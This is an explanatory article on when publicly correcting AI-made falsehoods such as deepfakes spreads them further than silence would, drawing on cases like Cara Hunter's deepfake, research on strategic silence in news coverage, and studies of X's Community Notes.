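# When correcting AI-generated falsehoods spreads them further than silence

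## What a correction changes, and how to compare it with silence

A correction is a public statement that a claim is false. Fact-checkers, news organisations, governments, companies and social media users publish corrections, usually so that fewer people will believe the claim. But a correction has to mention the claim, which can introduce it to people who had never heard of it, so silence would sometimes have left fewer people misled. Researchers and fact-checkers were debating when that happens well before artificial intelligence (AI) let almost anyone fake a face or a voice, and the question now comes up more often because of these tools.

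In April 2022, Cara Hunter was defending a seat in the Northern Ireland Assembly when a stranger sent her a pornographic clip that was circulating on WhatsApp. It was a deepfake that put her face on another woman's body, and the election was less than three weeks away. According to The Guardian's *‘It was extremely pornographic’* (2025), her party advised her to ignore it. The party thought a press release would link her name to the word "pornography" and send people looking for the video, so that if 10,000 people already knew of it, 100,000 would know afterwards. Hunter feared that silence would look like an admission that the clip was real, but she followed the advice, campaigned as normal and won by 14 votes. With a margin that small, either choice could have decided the result, and nobody counted how many people knew of the video.

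The party was worried about how many people would know of the video at all, which is what its numbers covered, while Hunter, the candidate, was worried about how many of those people would think it was genuine.

### Reach, belief and two ways of meeting a correction

A claim's reach is the number of people who encounter it, and its belief is the number who would say it is true if asked. A correction amplifies a claim if it raises either number above what it would have been under silence. It helps to specify which number rose, because a correction can greatly increase reach without increasing belief. Belief is also narrower than influence. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook et al., 2020), a consensus guide by 22 researchers, gives the example of someone who accepts that a relative did not get food poisoning from a restaurant after all but still avoids eating there.

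Synthetic misinformation is a false or misleading claim whose text, image, audio or video someone made or altered with AI. Like the handbook's definition of misinformation, this one does not depend on intent, so someone who forwards a fake thinking it is real is spreading synthetic misinformation too.

AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). In *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), Full Fact counted four published checks with suspected AI involvement in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. Full Fact chooses which claims to check, so these figures reflect its workload better than they reflect how common such content is online.

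A correction can be attached to the falsehood or standalone, and the same text can be both. In 2025 a video appeared to show George Freeman, a Conservative member of the UK Parliament, announcing that he was joining the rival party Reform UK. Full Fact's *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake* traced the outfit and background to a video that Freeman had posted in April 2020, and judged the clip very likely AI-made. Full Fact published the article on its website and also used it to rate the claim false for Facebook's fact-checking scheme. The rating is an attached correction when it appears on the fake post, where nearly everyone who sees it also has the fake in front of them. The article is a standalone correction for a reader who didn't know the video existed. Full Fact's weekly email has 74,000 subscribers, and a fact-check sent in it will be standalone for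 many of them.

### Counting believers

The two kinds of correction differ in whom they reach, so a comparison with silence has to count several groups of people separately. The following sum does that:

Change in believers = B·e + S·g − a·A·d − P·g

A positive result means that the correction leaves more believers than silence would, and a negative result means fewer.

The correction is for the people who would meet the claim if the would-be corrector stayed silent, including those who have already met it. A is the number of these people. The correction reaches only a share of them, a, and lowers by d the chance that each person it reaches believes the claim. It therefore directly reduces the number of believers by a·A·d.

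B is the number who first hear of the claim from the correction and would otherwise have stayed ignorant of it. Their chance of believing changes by e. If e is above zero, the correction has planted the claim in some of them. (Someone who reads the correction on Monday and would have met the fake on Thursday belongs in A, since for that person the correction works as a warning. Counting each person once keeps the sum honest.)

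The last two quantities concern people who never see the correction. S is the number of extra uncorrected exposures that the correction causes. For example, someone who reads a denial might find the clip and forward it to a friend who never sees the denial. Or a user might repost a false story to mock it. Vraga and Bode (2025), in *Correcting What’s True*, found that audiences take such sharing as endorsement, so they miss the debunking. P is the number of uncorrected exposures that the correction prevents, for instance because users stop sharing the post or a platform shows it to fewer people. The chance that one uncorrected exposure creates a believer is g.

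"Silence" in this sum means silence from one speaker. If five newspapers are going to debunk a video anyway, a sixth article adds few people to B, because most of its readers would have heard of the video from the other five.

In 2025 Donald Trump briefly posted an AI-made video about "medbeds", imaginary machines said to cure every disease, and then deleted it. In *From Margins to Mainstream*, written for the health policy organisation KFF, Yilma and Luther (2025) argue that the critical coverage carried the claim to people who had not known of it, an effect that belongs to B. They add that social media algorithms promote whatever provokes a reaction, so posts mocking a claim can travel as far as posts promoting it, and that any reporting keeps a claim in view for longer. Those effects increase both B and S. Yilma and Luther do not count the new audience or measure what it came to believe,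 so the case establishes only that coverage extended the claim's reach.

### Two invented cases

Suppose an obscure fake would reach 5,000 people if left alone. A news organisation debunks it to 2 million people who had never heard of it, and one in twenty of the original 5,000 sees the article. Now suppose a viral fake would reach 10 million people if left alone. A correction reaches a fifth of them, along with the same 2 million newcomers. In both cases, the correction lowers the chance of believing the fake by 10 percentage points among the exposed people who see the correction, and S and P are zero.

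| | Obscure fake | Viral fake |
|---|---|---|
| Would meet the claim under silence (A) | 5,000 | 10 million |
| Share of them the correction reaches (a) | 5% | 20% |
| Drop in their chance of believing (d) | 10 points | 10 points |
| First hear of it from the correction (B) | 2 million | 2 million |
| Believers removed (a·A·d) | 25 | 200,000 |
| Break-even e | about 1 in 80,000 | 10 points |

The last row gives the break-even e, the change in newcomers' belief at which the correction does exactly as much harm as good. With S and P at zero, it equals a·A·d divided by B. For the obscure fake, 250 people who had met the claim see the correction, and 25 of them stop believing it. If more than 1 newcomer in 80,000 ends up believing the claim, silence was better. For the viral fake, the correction would have to make newcomers 10 points more likely to believe the claim it denies before it did as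 much harm as good. That is as much as it lowers belief among people who had seen the fake.

In the viral case the answer is clear on any plausible e, provided the fake is viral and the correction reaches a fair share of its audience. Both conditions occur, though not always together. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) recorded more than two million views and 83,000 shares for one fake, which Radio-Canada reported had drawn over three million views in a day. For a, Poynter (2019) compared an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, with the fact-checks of it. The altered video, which was not AI-made, had drawn more than 88,000 reactions, shares and comments, and the fact-checks together only about 19,000. Engagement is a poor stand-in for views, and nobody knows how far the two audiences overlapped,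 but it seems normal for a correction to reach only a minority of the fake's audience.

The obscure case is harder, and measuring e more carefully will not settle it. If a tenth of people believe a claim, an experiment would need about nine billion participants in each of two groups to detect a change of 1 in 80,000 by the usual statistical standards. An experiment can therefore show that e is not large, but not that it is below the break-even point for an obscure fake and a big audience. S adds to the problem. If one uncorrected exposure in ten creates a believer, 250 extra exposures wipe out the whole gain, which happens if just one newcomer in 8,000 passes the fake on to one other person.

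This helps resolve an apparent contradiction in the advice to communicators. Lewandowsky and colleagues write that hearing a myth for the first time in a correction "does little damage", and on the same page that "the less said about an unknown myth the better". Both can be right, because a little damage per person, added up over a large B, can exceed a benefit of 25 people. Even where it doesn't, a fact-checker with limited time has better uses for it.

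Hunter's case falls between the two. By her party's guess, A was about 10,000 and B would have been about 90,000. If a press release had reached a fifth of the first group and lowered their chance of believing the clip by 10 points, 200 people would have stopped believing it, and the break-even e would have been 1 in 450. It is unclear whether a firm denial from the victim would leave one newcomer in 450 thinking the clip is real, so the party's numbers did not justify silence on belief alone. The party's case for silence rested on the risk that people would look for the video, and that voters would see Hunter "through a sexual lens" whether or not they believed it.

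### A measured case

Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2021) estimated something close to B·e in *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption*, which examined a rumour, with no AI involved, that Japan would run out of toilet paper in early 2020. They sorted tweets into those that spread the rumour, denied it or reported empty shelves, then counted the followers of every account that retweeted them. By that count, about 112 million possible viewers saw only denials and about 311,000 saw only the rumour. These totals overstate the audience, because followers don't see every retweet and the researchers must have counted some accounts more than once, having collected only 97 million. Still, the ratio is about 360 to 1, and even a quarter of that would leave B far above A.

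Iizuka and colleagues then fitted these audiences to daily toilet-paper sales in 1,200 supermarkets. Each viewer who saw only the rumour was associated with a rise in sales more than a hundred times as large as that for each viewer who saw only a denial. But so many more people saw only a denial (a tiny e but an enormous B) that they accounted for about three times as much of the extra buying as those who saw only the rumour.

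This evidence is limited, partly because the fit rests on nineteen daily figures. Denials may also have increased because shelves were emptying, rather than the other way around. And purchases don't measure belief. A shopper who knows that the factories are full may still stock up because they expect others to panic, so the denials could have emptied the shelves without misleading anyone.

In the same paper's simulations, more denials meant more buying when the rumour spread as weakly as it did in reality, with 0.186% of the people who had seen only the rumour passing it on. Once that rate exceeded about 2%, more denials meant less buying, so correcting the rumour did more good than ignoring it. Iizuka and colleagues also tried a rule under which only users who had already seen the rumour retweet a denial. This cut B while keeping some of the benefit to A. Sales came out 40% below the real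 figure, or about 30% below the model's own run at the real retweet rate, which is the fairer comparison. An attached correction works on much the same principle.

### Silence does not hold the claim still

The comparison so far has treated A as a known number, but the person deciding does not know it, and it can grow while they wait. Hunter's party spoke of the 10,000 who knew "now", but the clip was still going round on WhatsApp, where nobody outside a chat can watch it spread. Old fakes also come back. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) dealt with an AI-made explosion that had been circulating since 2025 and was now being shared with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. Anyone who dismissed the explosion video in 2025 as too minor to mention was right about its audience then, but that audience has since grown.

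A small chance that a fake will spread widely changes the result a lot. Suppose the obscure fake has a one in ten chance of reaching 10 million people instead of 5,000. The expected value of A is then about a million. If the early correction still reaches one in twenty of the fake's audience, it removes about 5,000 believers on average, and the break-even e rises from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 400.

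That calculation favors early correction by assuming that people who see the fake next month will see an article from this month. If they won't, it may be better to wait, watch and have the correction ready, as Lewandowsky and colleagues advise while a myth remains largely unknown. Waiting is also risky, since a fake can reach most of its audience in a day, as the Canadian one may have. No one can reliably predict which obscure fakes will spread widely. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) lists the tipping point among the open research problems and suggests predicting it with time-series analysis of how past claims spread.

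The value of e can also be negative, which means that newcomers who see a correction are less likely to believe the claim than if they had heard nothing. This can happen because some people would guess that a claim is true without having heard it. If asked whether toilet paper is about to run short, for example, some people will say yes, and a denial can change their minds. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, cite an earlier experiment that found this effect, but in their own three experiments newcomers were on the whole no more misled than people who had heard nothing. When people distrust whoever issues the correction, e can become positive, though *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports mixed results on this.

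A negative e matters most for broad claims that many people already half suspect, and much less for a deepfake of a particular event. Hardly anyone in Britain would have guessed unprompted that George Freeman had joined Reform UK, so a denial could remove almost no belief among people who had not seen the video. For this kind of fake, e can rise but cannot fall much below zero.

### Harms outside the count

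The sum counts every believer equally. A person who stops taking medicine because they believe in a fake cure counts as much as a person who believes that a singer fell off a stage. Anyone using the sum for a real decision has to weight each believer by the harm the belief could do. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, rated 58.9% of its 112 items as having no or very limited potential for consequences, so for many fakes the weight is close to zero.

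A pornographic deepfake degrades the person it depicts even when every viewer knows it is fake, and each new viewer adds to the distress. After the clip spread, people Hunter knew crossed the road to avoid her, and a man approached her in the street and asked for oral sex, though some of these people presumably thought the video was real. A press release could convince everyone that such a video is fake and still leave the victim worse off, if enough of its readers then watch it. Silence is hard on the victim too. Hunter had to sit her uncle down and explain that the video was not real, then do the same with her father.

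The other loss is trust in true statements. Freeman put the audience for the fake defection at thousands of constituents and tens of thousands more people nationally. The MP denied it immediately, but recalls in *I was the victim of an AI deepfake* that some people asked whether the denial was fake too. Those people did not necessarily believe in the defection, but they were no longer sure of a genuine statement from their own representative, and a count of people who believe the false claim misses them. Yilma and Luther describe a similar loss from the medbeds story, in which a reader can reject the machines as nonsense and still become more convinced that powerful institutions hide cures. That reader would answer correctly if asked about medbeds, but may not believe the next true thing a health authority tells them.

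## News coverage and the case for strategic silence

A newspaper or broadcaster that debunks a false claim often reaches far more people than the claim did, so news coverage can add many people to B, those who first hear of a claim from its correction. The obvious remedy is strategic silence, which means deliberately not mentioning a claim in public to avoid giving it an audience. Editors and campaigners were arguing about this decades before the internet, though often over people who wanted publicity rather than false claims.

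### How an obscure claim reaches the front page

In February 2018, after a mass shooting at a school in Parkland, Florida, users of the message board 4chan invented links between the gunman and white supremacist groups, then waited for reporters to come looking. Phillips (2018) describes the hoax in *The Oxygen of Amplification*, a study of how journalists cover extremists and hoaxers. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, published the claim first. It cited the leader of the group the gunman had supposedly trained with, whom the hoaxers had also fooled. Other outlets followed, and the hoax became front-page news. "All it takes is a single article," one commenter wrote on Gab, a social network popular with white nationalists.

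Those journalists believed the claim, but a debunking can spread the same way. A reporter who watches fringe forums writes about a post, and the article reaches the outlet's regular readers, most of whom never visit such forums. Other newsrooms then run their own versions because editors expect reporters to cover what everyone else is covering. Phillips calls this iterative reporting. Readers discuss the story on social media, and a busy discussion gives editors a reason to publish again. Most of the people added at each step would otherwise never have seen the claim, so B rises while the number of already exposed people who see the correction barely changes.

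King, Schneer and White (2017), whom Phillips cites, tested experimentally whether news coverage causes public discussion. They got small and medium-sized American outlets to publish stories on agreed policy subjects in one of two weeks, chosen at random, and used the other week as a comparison. Over the week, the stories added Twitter posts equal to about 62.7% of an ordinary day's total on the subject, so the week's discussion grew by something like 9%. The experiment shows that coverage causes discussion even when the outlets are small. But the stories were ordinary policy reporting and the researchers counted posts, so it doesn't measure how many people learn of a falsehood from a debunking.

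### Do people learn of false stories from the news?

*Causes and consequences of mainstream media dissemination of fake news* (Tsfati, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the evidence and concluded that many people who hear false stories probably hear them through mainstream news coverage. Part of the argument is that few people visit the sites that invent the stories. One study followed 300 French and Italian websites that fact-checkers had caught publishing false news, and none of them reached more than 3.5% of the online population in an average month of 2017. In the United States in 2016, an average real news site had more than 40 times as many monthly visitors as an average fake one.

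Yet surveys show that many people know the stories. In a survey for BuzzFeed, nearly 33% of respondents recalled seeing a false headline from the 2016 US election campaign, compared with 57% for a real one, and they rated three quarters of the false headlines they recalled as accurate. More than a third of American adults thought "Pizzagate", the story that tied Hillary Clinton's campaign to a paedophile ring, was probably or definitely true. If few people visited the source, many of those who knew a story must have heard it elsewhere. Tsfati and colleagues think that mainstream coverage, most of it meant to correct the record, reached more people than social media did. They call this evidence circumstantial and note that nobody had estimated how many people come across false stories in mainstream news.

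The mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. In another survey the review cites, close to 20% of respondents recalled the leading false stories of 2016, but many also recalled "placebo" stories that had never circulated, so recall overstates exposure. Website visits understate exposure, since people can read a false headline on Facebook without clicking. The review cites a finding that the most popular false stories drew more attention on Facebook than the most popular mainstream ones in the last weeks of the campaign. Friends and partisan broadcasters also pass stories on. Some people who tell a pollster that a story is "probably true" may be hearing it for the first time and guessing.

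Pizzagate fits the argument less well than the survey figure suggests. Tsfati and colleagues found 34 mentions of the term in 12 mainstream American outlets, an average of fewer than three each, before 4 December 2016, when a believer opened fire in the Washington pizzeria at the centre of the story. Hundreds of mentions followed the shooting, which would have made the news even under a policy of silence. The survey on belief in Pizzagate came out later that month, so it can't separate the effect of the early debunkings from that of the later reports.

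The review does not compare a false story that the press covered with a similar one that it ignored. Such pairs are rare because editors choose to cover claims that are already spreading, and a claim that stays obscure after they ignore it leaves almost no evidence to study. An experiment like King, Schneer and White's could provide the comparison, but researchers would have to ask newspapers to publicise randomly chosen falsehoods.

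The figures also describe the media of 2016 to 2019. In *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification*, Phillips (2024) revisits the earlier study and finds that journalism no longer shapes public discussion as it did a few years before, since millions of people now get their news from platforms such as TikTok. If so, a newspaper's debunking probably adds less to B today, and a larger share of any amplification comes from elsewhere.

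### Silence as a policy before the internet

In 1942 the Boston Herald began a column, the Rumor Clinic, that printed and refuted war rumours, and dozens of newspapers copied it. The US Office of War Information worried that such columns could introduce rumours to readers who had not heard them. The Herald relied on volunteers to report what they had heard, so it knew that a rumour was circulating but not how many people had heard it. An editor who finds a fake in a private WhatsApp group today also cannot tell how many people have seen it.

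After the war, the American Jewish Committee promoted a "quarantine" of professional antisemites. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, reported that this meant denying them "unwarranted publicity". In a pamphlet, S. Andhil Fineberg, a consultant to the Committee, told Jewish groups not to debate bigots, sue them for libel or, in most cases, protest when bigots hired a hall. He also told the groups to give full information to anyone friendly who asked, and to warn a town's opinion leaders privately before a bigot arrived. The warnings were meant for people who would meet the bigot anyway, and for as few others as possible.

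George Lincoln Rockwell, who founded the American Nazi Party in 1959, made the policy hard to maintain. He had perhaps 30 hard-core followers. According to Potok, in *Radical Right Uses ‘In Your Face’ Tactics to Gain Political Traction*, most newspapers ignored him, mainly because Jewish groups had persuaded them to. Rockwell responded with stunts too strange to ignore, such as rallies in full Nazi uniform in central Washington.

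In *When Hate Came to Town*, Powell (1997) reconstructs one of these stunts. In May 1961 Rockwell sent a van marked "hate bus" to New Orleans to picket the opening of *Exodus*, a film about the founding of Israel. The ADL's local committee met on a Monday evening, and by noon on Tuesday its members had contacted the city's three television stations, ten radio stations and three major daily newspapers. But local Holocaust survivors refused to ignore a man in a swastika armband. About 20 of them walked towards him outside the cinema, some carrying baseball bats and iron pipes, and the police arrested Rockwell before the survivors reached him. Powell's notes cite front-page stories in two New Orleans dailies that week, so even a well-connected committee with only sixteen outlets to call could not keep him out of the news.

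The policy did better when there was no confrontation to report. An ADL bulletin reproduced by UNC Libraries describes Rockwell's 1967 speech at Wake Forest University in North Carolina. The ADL had briefed the media and college officials beforehand on his need for publicity. The audience neither cheered nor jeered, even when he finished and stood staring at them expectantly. Then a Black student told Rockwell that he preferred the United States as it was and walked out, and others followed. The ADL had reason to present the evening as a success.

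Support for the quarantine had faded by the end of the 1970s. In 1977 a small Nazi group announced a march through Skokie, an Illinois suburb where thousands of Holocaust survivors lived. The group never marched there, but more than a year of court battles gave it enormous publicity. Dalin (1980), in *Jews, Nazis, and Civil Liberties*, reports a growing consensus among American Jews that ignoring such groups was "inappropriate and outdated". American Jews had planned a counter-demonstration for 50,000 people, and the Nazis cancelled their march a few days beforehand. Many people thought the size of the planned protest had scared them off, but a judge had also just cleared the way for the group to rally in a Chicago park, which its leader said he had wanted all along.

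These cases are only a partial guide to handling a fake video. The quarantine was meant to limit Rockwell's audience, and people could tell he was a Nazi without reading it in a newspaper. People who see a convincing fake may believe it, and silence does not help them.

### From strategic silence to strategic amplification

Phillips returned to the question for the 2018 study and interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media about how they had covered trolls, hoaxes and white nationalists around the 2016 election. Most were deeply concerned about publicising harmful falsehoods, and just as many worried about leaving them unreported. Coverage rewards the people behind a hoax and gives others a model to copy, but if a careful reporter holds back, a careless one may cover it first. Phillips thinks that debunkings of Pizzagate were exactly what some readers needed, but they made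 the story more credible to people who assume that journalists always lie.

Donovan and boyd, in *Stop the Presses?*, define strategic silence as the use of editorial discretion for the public good. Their model is news coverage of suicide and white violence, for which journalists developed professional codes about what to leave out. Those codes depended on editors, who decided much of what the public heard. Platform companies now arrange news alongside everyone else's posts, and people who want to spread a claim can manipulate search engines and recommendation systems directly. The American Press Institute quotes their judgment that editors' ability to balance public interest against public harm "has come undone". Donovan and boyd instead propose strategic amplification, under which newsrooms and platforms would take responsibility for what they spread and how their algorithms spread it.

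The choice then becomes how much of something to pass on, rather than whether to mention it. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, several outlets reported the attack without publishing or linking to the gunman's manifesto, and some did not name him. Silence about the shootings would have achieved nothing because everyone was going to hear about them, but most people had not read the manifesto.

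### The tipping-point test

The tipping point is the moment when a claim has spread so far that answering it does more good than ignoring it. Phillips takes the working definition from Claire Wardle, a co-founder of First Draft, which published guides for journalists on online falsehoods. It became the first of four questions that a science and technology writer interviewed by Phillips asks before reporting a falsehood:

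1. Has the story spread beyond the community where it started?
2. Would readers learn something useful from the debunking, such as how the hoaxers work?
3. Is there something readers could do about it?
4. Is the risk of entrenching the falsehood in some places worth dislodging it in others?

If every answer is no, the writer does not report the story for now. Read literally, this rule lets a writer publish after a single yes, and almost any debunking would get one because it can teach readers something. But Phillips also writes that reporting before the tipping point will only "provide oxygen", which makes the first question a condition every story must meet. This stricter reading protects B better.

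Even then, the first question sets a low bar, because it ignores the size of the outlet. The invented fake would reach 5,000 people if left alone. If 1,000 of them are outsiders, it has spread beyond its community, but a national outlet that debunked it to 2 million newcomers would still do harm if more than 1 in 80,000 of them ended up believing it. A local paper might have 20,000 readers, including 2,000 of the 5,000. If its article lowered their chance of believing it by 10 points, there would be 200 fewer believers, and the article would do harm only if more than 1 in 90 of its 18,000 newcomers came to believe the fake. The local paper therefore has a good case for publishing, and the national outlet doesn't. The American Press Institute likewise says that news organisations may reach their tipping points at different times, depending on the size, location and make-up of their audiences.

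Laura Norkin, a former editor at the website Refinery29, asks whether a claim would "just go away" if no one covered it. Answering that means predicting how many people would see the claim without coverage, and editors have little beyond experience to base the prediction on.

The slowed-down 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi easily met the test for news coverage. It had over a million views before The Washington Post wrote about it, and it targeted one of the country's most powerful politicians. YouTube had removed it while Facebook refused to, which gave reporters something to cover beyond the fake itself. The Post put "faked" first in its headline so that people would see the word even if search results cut the headline short.

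The medbeds video that Donald Trump posted and deleted in 2025 is a harder case. Nobody has published view counts from before and after the critical coverage, so it is unclear how much of the audience came from the news. On the first question, a president's post takes a claim well beyond its original believers, though it may not take it much further than his supporters. Phillips observes that Trump's posts on his own network circulate widely on the right while many other people never hear of them. On Norkin's question, the clip might well have disappeared after he deleted it, but the belief in medbeds was older than the clip and would have survived.

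The answer to the second question is yes, because a reader who learns that no such machine exists is less likely to put off real treatment. The case for a yes on the third is weaker, since most readers can do little except ask the White House why the president posted a fake. Answering the fourth requires the missing view counts and an estimate of how many newcomers came away thinking that powerful people hide cures.

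So the case for covering the video depends mostly on who posted it. The same clip from an anonymous account with a few hundred followers would have failed the first question. This suggests a narrow story, reporting that the president shared a fake cure and stating in one sentence that medbeds do not exist. Leaving out the clip and the list of supposed powers would give readers less to pass on. A newsroom that sells advertising by the click would find it hard to keep the story that short.

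### Objections and replies

Staying silent about a falsehood can abandon the people it harms. The survivors in New Orleans thought so, and the ADL's arguments about free speech and publicity did not persuade them. Cara Hunter, the Northern Irish candidate whose face appeared in a pornographic deepfake, feared that saying nothing would look like an admission. Defenders of silence can reply that victims can still be helped without press coverage, as they were by Fineberg's private warnings. Phillips advises reporters to ask targets of harassment, and ideally their families, which details they are comfortable seeing in print. These replies address the objection better for newspapers than for candidates, who may have to deny a fake in public to be believed at all.

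Silence is hard to coordinate. The New Orleans committee had sixteen outlets to call and still failed, and a fake today can reach an audience without passing through any newsroom. When other outlets are certain to cover a claim, one more article does little harm, so the case for silence is weaker. But if every editor assumes that the others will publish a claim nobody has covered yet, they all publish it, and a fake that might have stayed with 5,000 people reaches several national audiences. The rules on reporting suicide suggest a solution, because newsrooms agreed on general rules and did not have to negotiate each death. Individual users and influencers never agreed to any such code, though, and formal thresholds for platforms raise problems of their own.

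Silence can also look like concealment. When readers can see the claim elsewhere, those who already distrust the press may take its omission as proof of a cover-up. Phillips, whose earlier study did much to popularise restraint, now thinks that some outlets learned the lesson "a little too well". Because they stopped reporting many of Trump's false statements, people outside his networks became less aware of what he was telling his supporters. Voters can't judge a politician's honesty without knowing about the lies, so silence is least suited to falsehoods from people in power.

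The charge of concealment is weaker when the fake is anonymous, since readers lose little by not hearing of it. But if no reliable outlet has covered it, anyone who does hear of it and searches for more may find only the people promoting it. An outlet can publish a short fact-check on its website without putting it on the front page or sending it to subscribers. Most people who haven't seen the claim won't see the fact-check, but those who have can find it by searching.

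## Corrections on social platforms and the spread of the corrected post

More than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website, according to a 2017 study cited in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026). On social platforms, corrections can reach people who aren't looking for them. Someone can attach a note to the false post, reply to it, or write a separate post, which may quote it. These corrections can also change how many more people see the false post, because the software that selects posts for users' feeds responds to how people interact with them.

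### What ranking software makes of a correction

X is the easiest platform to examine because it publishes part of its ranking code. Social Media Today reports that the version released in August 2026 gives a reply or a quote-post (a repost with the user's own comment on top) a weight of about 5, a plain repost about 1 and a like 0.5. Copying a post's link to share it elsewhere has a weight of about 20, and reporting the post −234. Replies counted for even more in the code that Twitter published in 2023, when one reply was worth 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In PPC Land's list of the fifteen reactions that the January 2026 version tried to predict, a reply that exposes a fake falls under the same heading as a reply that praises it.

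*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code, explains that the weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, such as the chance that this person will reply to this post. The formula does not add points for replies the post already has, so an angry reply doesn't necessarily push the fake up everyone's feed. A debunking reply matters indirectly, because the software uses it to predict that its writer will answer similar posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the resulting feed, which treats outrage as if it were interest. Someone who argues with fakes will probably see more of them, and so may similar users. These extra viewers are inclined to object, so they are likely to be harder to fool than the fake's average viewer.

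X's ranking does not penalise a post for carrying a community note, as Chuai and colleagues point out, and according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), Meta does not automatically reduce the reach of such posts either. Any fall in spread after a note therefore has to start with users deciding not to share the post. A platform can also show the post to fewer people. Meta has claimed that doing this, along with labelling the post, cut later sharing by about 80%.

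### Measuring what a note does

Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to posts, has been studied more closely than any rival. X rolled it out to the general public in October 2022, and Meta has since introduced something similar. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only after raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that only 10.1% of notes were displayed, in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), an earlier version of their study.

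Researchers can use the other 90% as a comparison. If volunteers proposed notes on two similar posts and X displayed only one of the notes, the spread of the post without a displayed note suggests how the other post would have spread without one.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a displayed note. They compared each of these 6,757 with a weighted average of posts without a displayed note whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed nearly the same path until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the noted posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than the posts they were compared with.

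Chuai and colleagues analyzed 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched each noted post with one that had no displayed note but a similar author and topic, then compared how reposting changed in the two. They estimate that a note reduced reposts by 61.2% over the twelve hours after it appeared.

Posts without a displayed note are an imperfect comparison. Raters may have failed to agree because a post was partly true or because it divided them politically, and such posts might have spread differently anyway. Slaughter and colleagues got similar results when they limited the comparison to posts whose proposed notes had scored well. As a check, they also pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did and, as expected, found no effect in that hour. Notes very probably reduce sharing, but the exact percentage is less certain.

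### Most of the spread comes first

An early study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), found no evidence that introducing notes had reduced engagement with misleading tweets. The timing of notes helps reconcile this finding with later results. The median note in Chuai and colleagues' data appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but a noted post typically got half its reposts in the first 6.25 hours. Over the first 36 hours, notes prevented only 14.9% of reposts. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post.

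Slaughter and colleagues likewise estimate that notes reduced reposts by 11.6% and views by 5.5% over a post's whole life. Dividing these figures by the percentage reductions after the note appeared gives the share of activity that was still to come at that point, about 25% of reposts and 41% of views.

By these figures, a note reduces false belief mainly by informing people who still see the post. The average noted post would have drawn 2.89 million views without its note, about 1.2 million of them after the note appeared. The note prevented about 160,000 of those later views, which is P, the number of uncorrected exposures that a correction prevents. The other views, a little over a million, still happened, but with the note attached. Suppose, as in the earlier invented cases, that a correction lowers the chance of believing the fake by 10 points and that one uncorrected exposure in ten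 creates a believer. The note then prevents about 100,000 believers by informing viewers and only about 16,000 by keeping the post away from people. One person can account for several views, and many people scroll past notes, but about five viewers in six would have to ignore the note for the two effects to be equal.

Late notes, by contrast, can increase a post's reach. Among posts that got their note more than 47 hours after publication, Slaughter and colleagues found 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than expected. Posts with few reposts also sometimes got a small boost. The researchers suggest that a note can draw attention to a stale post. Likes and reposts still fell after late notes, so the additional viewers were not endorsing the post. In the sum, these viewers belong to B, the people who hear of the claim only because of the correction, but unlike readers of a news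 story, they also see the fake itself. Their numbers are small because a two-day-old post has little growth left.

Some authors delete a post in response to a note. X displays a note when its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, so Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below that threshold, which should otherwise differ little. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher for posts just above it. Across all the posts in the 2024 version of the study, authors deleted 17.3% of those with a displayed note and 9.8% of the rest. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports a lower estimate from other researchers, that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note. Deletion adds to P, but only for people who haven't yet seen the post.

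*Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) found more moral outrage in replies once X displayed a note, most of it aimed at the post. Replies that did not mention the note scored 73.3% higher for outrage than replies that did. On average, the outrage did not spread the post further, even though replies count as engagement. Slaughter and colleagues collected their data in 2023, when a reply was worth 27 retweets in the ranking, so any effect of the ranking is already in their totals, which show fewer views and replies. Late notes are the exception, since replies and views rose together after them. This could be because ranking software rewarded the argument or because people simply came to look.

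Notes reduce reposts less among users who already know the author's account. In Chuai and colleagues' data, reposts fell by 58.6% among users who had interacted with the author before and by 68.2% among those who had not. Notes were also less effective on accounts with many followers. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that followers do not leave an author whose post receives a note. A note is therefore less effective against a fake posted by a politician with a devoted following than against the same fake from a stranger.

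### Notes on AI-made images and video

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 X posts with images or video on which volunteers had proposed notes. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into AI-made, edited and miscaptioned (genuine pictures with a false description). AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the top 1% of posts by engagement as among all image posts. The ratio for AI-made videos was 1.25. Most of that engagement was likes, with relatively few replies and reposts, so arguments in the replies probably don't explain the reach of AI-made posts.

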